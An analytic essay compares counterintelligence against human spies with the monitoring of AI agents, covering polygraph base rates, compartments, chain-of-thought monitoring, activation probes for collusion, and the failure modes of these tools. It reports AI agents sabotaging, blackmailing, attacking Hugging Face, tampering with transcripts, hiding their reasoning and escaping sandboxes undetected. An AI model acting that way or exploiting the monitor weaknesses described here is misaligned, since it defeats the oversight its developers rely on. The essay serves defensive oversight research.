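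A developer is in a stronger position than the Canadian police because it runs the agents. It can stop an agent, examine its files and continue the conversation in its place, without having to persuade a member of the group to change sides. It first has to know which agent to stop, so authentication makes random stings harder but offers much less protection once the developer has a suspect.

Compartments seem to carry over to AI agents most easily. A developer can give every agent a separate set of files and permissions, and can change them in seconds without offending anyone. The main lesson from Ames is to avoid giving one agent both sensitive data and an unrestricted way to communicate with the outside. An agent that reads customers' records could pass a fixed form to a second agent that writes to customers. This adds work at each handover, and some tasks will be hard to split.

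A two-person rule is weaker when both reviewers are copies of one model. If two independent reviewers each have a 5% chance of approving a harmful action, both will approve it 0.25% of the time. If they are copies that always make the same mistakes, that rises to 5%, and the second review adds no protection. A different company's model should be more independent, though probably not completely, since many models learn from similar text. A human reviewer would be more independent still but far slower, so a developer would have to save human approval for actions such as deleting a database or publishing code.

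### Agents as insiders

Pistillo and colleagues argue that governments should treat AI models in sensitive jobs as insider risks. They count an insider as a risk if it has authorised access and takes actions that could damage national security, deliberately or not. AI models already have such access. The US military runs them on classified networks, and its general AI service has more than 1.3 million users. In experiments, models have also taken harmful actions such as sabotage and blackmail. But most American rules on insider risk define an insider as a person, so programmes built on those rules may not cover AI.

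The memo recommends testing models in the conditions of the actual job, monitoring them continuously and adding controls to limit the harm from any that get past both. Graves would also create a new kind of counterintelligence officer to track which data each agent had used and which reports it had helped write, and to vet a model again whenever its training or job changed. If an agent turned out to have distorted intelligence reports for six months, the agency would need to know which of its conclusions to reconsider, and the developer could not work that out for it by repairing the model.

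This is a good argument about access. Both Ames and Hanssen did their damage with permissions their employers had given them, so a check for break-ins would have found nothing. Graves and Pistillo and colleagues made the argument in June 2026, weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. That attack was partly a break-in, but it began with agents using access OpenAI had given them.

Pistillo and colleagues go too far when they call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people. The harm may be the same, but investigators would have different evidence of it. Taylor and Snow found that money was the main motive in 55% of their cases, which is why investigators look at bank accounts. An AI agent has no personal finances to examine. However, as Graves notes, an agency can copy an agent, question it at length and partly inspect its internal workings,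 which it can't do to an officer.

The more serious objection is that nobody knows which warning signs to look for. In *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer write that security staff struggle to identify valid signs even in people, and that many of their practices have little solid evidence behind them. Martin and Mercer think it is even harder to know what to look for in an AI system, and expect AI insiders to be better than people at avoiding detection.

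The record of American spies supports the first part of this. Ames showed almost every warning sign, but so did colleagues who were just drunk or disorganised. Hanssen apparently showed fewer. Ames was exposed because he had unexplained wealth and was one of the few people who had known about the lost cases. An AI agent may also have something that its job can't explain, like Ames's house. OpenAI, for example, found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files that their work did not explain.

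One case does not show that this sign is reliable, because nobody has published how often harmless agents pick up credentials or files they don't need. A developer could measure this by running thousands of copies of an agent on ordinary work, counting the unexplained items, and comparing the count with that from runs in which it has planted an opportunity to misbehave. No intelligence service could do this with its officers. The developer would have to repeat the test for each new model, because a sign that worked for one might not work for the next. The comparison could also be unreliable if a model recognised the planted opportunity.

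## Detecting intent when no message is sent

Unexplained files can show that an agent has already done something outside its job. But an agent with a harmful aim may do nothing unusual until it acts. If it works alone, it doesn't need a covert channel, so the overseer has no signaling convention to learn or receiver to watch. Many copies of a model with the same aim may not need to communicate either, since each can do a little damage on its own.

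Suppose an agent leaves a security flaw in a program. The flaw looks the same whether the agent introduced it by mistake or deliberately. If it was a mistake, the developer only has to fix it, but if it was sabotage, the developer also has to recheck everything else the model has written.

The overseer can try to judge the agent's intent beforehand or wait for it to act. Waiting is reasonable if the harm is easy to see and undo, as when a bad change makes a program fail its tests, but it is a poor plan if the flaw will go unnoticed for a year.

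### The polygraph

Governments have long tried to detect deception with the polygraph, a machine that records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions. Ames passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991, while he was spying for Moscow.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence for using the polygraph to screen government employees. It measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen liar's chart looks more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person's, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. The median across 52 sets of laboratory data was 0.86. Laboratory volunteers have much less to lose than a spy, so this figure may not apply to real screening. The council called the evidence as a whole "scanty and scientifically weak".

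For its best-known example, the council assumed a slightly better test, with an index of 0.90, and imagined using it on 10,000 employees, ten of them spies:

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent people who fail | Chance that someone who fails is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | About 1 in 200 |
| Set to spare innocent people | 2 | 8 | 39 | About 1 in 20 |

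Stephen Fienberg, the statistician who chaired the panel, told IT World Canada that a low threshold labels many truthful people as deceptive, while a high one misses too many deceptive people. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires a more accurate test.

As with the wartime mail, the results are poor mainly because the base rate is low. When the threshold is set to catch most spies, 80% of spies and 16% of innocent people fail the test, so failing makes someone about five times as likely to be a spy. But only one employee in 1,000 is a spy, so only about five in 1,000 of those who fail are spies. If the same test were given to ten suspects, one of them guilty, someone who failed would have about a 36% chance of being the spy.

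Testing people repeatedly helps less than it seems to. If the results were independent, a spy with a 20% chance of passing each test would pass two tests only 4% of the time. The results probably aren't independent, because someone who stays calm during one test is likely to stay calm during the next.

Screening fewer people helps if the screeners choose them well. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, the department cut its screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–07. With a 16% false-alarm rate, that would reduce the number of innocent people who fail from about 3,200 to 400 or fewer. If spies are more common in the most sensitive jobs, the proportion of spies among those tested would also rise.

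### A million agent runs

The same arithmetic applies on a larger scale to a monitor that screens AI agents for hidden aims. Suppose a developer runs a million agent tasks in a week, and in 100 of them the agent is secretly pursuing a harmful aim. Nobody knows the real number. All the error rates below are also hypothetical for AI agents, though those in the top two rows come from the polygraph example.

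| Share of harmful runs caught | Share of innocent runs flagged | Harmful runs caught | Innocent runs flagged | Chance that a flagged run is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16% | 80 | About 160,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 20% | 0.4% | 20 | About 4,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 80% | 0.1% | 80 | About 1,000 | 1 in 14 |
| 80% | 0.01% | 80 | About 100 | 4 in 9 |

At 15 minutes per flagged run, reviewing the runs in the top row would take about 40,000 hours, or 20 years for one full-time reviewer. Those in the third row would take about 270 hours, which a small team could manage in a week. Both monitors catch the same number of harmful runs, so the difference in review time comes entirely from their false-alarm rates.

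The developer could pass the flagged runs to another monitor before a person saw them. If that monitor also caught 80% of harmful runs and wrongly flagged 0.1% of innocent ones, and its errors were independent of the first monitor's, the 1,080 runs in the third row would shrink to about 64 harmful runs and one innocent one. But the second monitor may repeat many of the first one's mistakes, especially if both run on the same model.

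The developer could also follow the Energy Department's example and concentrate on agents with dangerous permissions. If only 20,000 of the million runs could change important systems, a 0.1% false-alarm rate would produce about 20 false alarms among them. This works only if the developer knows what its agents can do, and in July OpenAI didn't know its agents could reach one another.

### Reading a model's visible reasoning

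Developers can often look for signs of intent in a model's visible reasoning, where the July agents plainly described their cheating. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study, found that monitors that read this reasoning outperformed those that saw only the agent's actions. Longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. The study described the leading models of the time as generally, but not perfectly, monitorable.

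The newest models make that encouraging result less reassuring. A monitor can read only what a model writes, and models increasingly solve hard problems without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study by Taylor and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. The best model tested earlier solved problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

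Sabotaging a company would probably involve more steps than solving a maths problem, as well as some surprises, so agents may still need to write down a plan for it. But an agent that can do 40 minutes of a student's work without writing anything down has room for much more unwritten planning than one that can do only six minutes' worth.

Taylor and colleagues also tested whether models could leave specified content out of their reasoning when told to. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. These tests show only that models can do this when instructed, and Taylor and colleagues don't report how often models do it in ordinary use.

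Watching only an agent's actions is not a safe alternative. In another of the institute's experiments, researchers asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which restrict what an agent can reach, while a monitor checked the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. 凤凰网 adds that this was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and that the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that took the most complicated steps.

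OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) investigated the causes of the decline by measuring how well models reason without writing and how well they can control what they write. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training were also better at unwritten reasoning, and some changes to a model's architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour, and training on text produced by other models could each increase a model's control over its written reasoning.

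Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect stand-ins for how easily a monitor can catch a model, but still conclude that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their reasoning. Developers could not remove the causes without losing other progress, because the causes are largely the same things that make models more useful.

### Looking inside the model

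A developer can also examine a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that the model computes as it reads and writes. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic considers such methods more urgent because models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Anthropic already uses some of them to monitor its own models, but does not yet think the methods are reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

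*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such method, which translates activations into ordinary language. It starts with two copies of the model being studied. One copy writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to contain useful information about the activation.

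Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. The researchers had to check these findings with other methods, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward descriptions that are true or easy to understand. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code, like the prisoners in Simmons's problem, and a person reading the descriptions would miss part of what they conveyed.

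A simpler tool is a probe, a small program that learns to sort activations into two groups, such as those of honest and colluding agents. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* tested probes on NARCBench, a set of simulated tasks. The researchers trained the probes on committee discussions in which some agents were told to collude, then tried them on blackjack games in which agents secretly helped one another count cards. On each of four models, the best method scored between 0.99 and 1.00 on the same accuracy index that the National Research Council used. By comparison, a Claude Sonnet model that read the transcripts caught 11 of 20 colluding games, even after seeing examples of the probes' training data.

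What the probes had learned carried over only partly to environments from other studies, where agents had colluded without being instructed to. A probe would be most valuable in these cases, because the agents may rarely mention that they are coordinating. In one environment, they did so in only two of 229 episodes of collusion.

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* offers a likely explanation. In the earlier tests, every colluding agent had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could score well just by recognising the instruction. Its two authors added agents that received the same instruction but refused to follow it:

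| Comparison | Accuracy index |
|---|---|
| Probe built by the published method: colluders and refusers | 0.46 |
| Probe that had also learned from refusers: colluders and refusers | 1.00 |
| The same probe, after removing the instruction from the prompt | 0.61 |
| Probe that had learned from agents' free choices, also without the instruction | 0.73 |

The published method did no better than guessing. The probe also trained on agents that refused seemed perfect, but it relied mostly on the instruction and on a note in those agents' prompts saying they had declined. It also flagged 59% of groups whose agents received the instruction but never acted on it.

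A polygraph has a similar problem. An honest officer who once turned down a recruitment offer from a foreign intelligence service might react strongly to a question about foreign contacts, and the chart wouldn't show whether guilt or an unpleasant memory caused the reaction.

The probe in the last row of the table gives a more hopeful result. It was trained on data from agents that all had the same prompt and decided for themselves whether to collude, so it could not learn to recognise the instruction. Its score of 0.73 suggests that the activations contain some trace of the decision. In another test, the researchers trained the collusive goal into the agents and gave them no instruction. Probes identified these agents with an index of 0.995, though the probes may have been responding to some other side effect of the training.

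A monitor can have a high index and still miss many collusion attempts. With the instruction left in place, the probe trained on free choices had an index of 0.91 for whole groups, about the same as the polygraph in the council's example. The same probe caught only 45% of collusion attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and nobody has tested how well it would find lone agents with hidden aims.

### Where the comparison with the polygraph fails

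People can try to beat a polygraph with mental exercises. IT World Canada notes that even silently counting backwards can change a person's bodily responses. AI agents may also be able to affect a probe's results. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* cites an experiment in which researchers warned colluding agents that a probe was watching. The probe still ranked them as more suspicious than honest agents, but fewer of them scored above the threshold the researchers had set beforehand.

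The evidence about both tools is also thin. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) states that many techniques for monitoring AI are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. But a developer can improve the evidence much faster than polygraph researchers could. Those researchers had few confirmed spies to study and relied heavily on volunteers lying in a laboratory. A developer can train a model to have a hidden aim and count how many of its runs the monitor misses. The main doubt is whether a deliberately trained aim resembles one that a model picked up by accident, and the NARCBench results suggest that the difference can be large.

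Removing the instruction from a prompt also showed what the probe was responding to. An examiner could not have run a similar test on Ames, because it would have required erasing one of his memories.

Pausing an agent by mistake does far less harm than ending an officer's career by mistake, so the developer can also accept a lower threshold than an employer should, at least for runs that a machine can recheck before a person has to.

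The base rate may also change far more suddenly among agents than among people. Spies are rare partly because each one decides separately to betray an employer. Copies of one model share a training history, so a fault in training could give thousands of them the same harmful aim at once. At least 20% of the July agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. If the base rate were that high, even the polygraph's loose threshold would be useful, because more than half of the runs it flagged would be harmful.

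A developer might notice such a change from the number of alarms, even if it could not trust any single alarm. The monitor that catches 80% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones normally flags about 1,080 runs in a million. If a new version of the model had a harmful aim in 1% of its runs, the monitor would flag about 9,000 in a million.

The calculation assumes that the false-alarm rate stays the same, and a new model or a new kind of task could easily change it. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, new prompt wording pushed false alarms above the limit the researchers had set. The developer would have to measure the rate again on runs it knew were benign before concluding that the model had changed for the worse.
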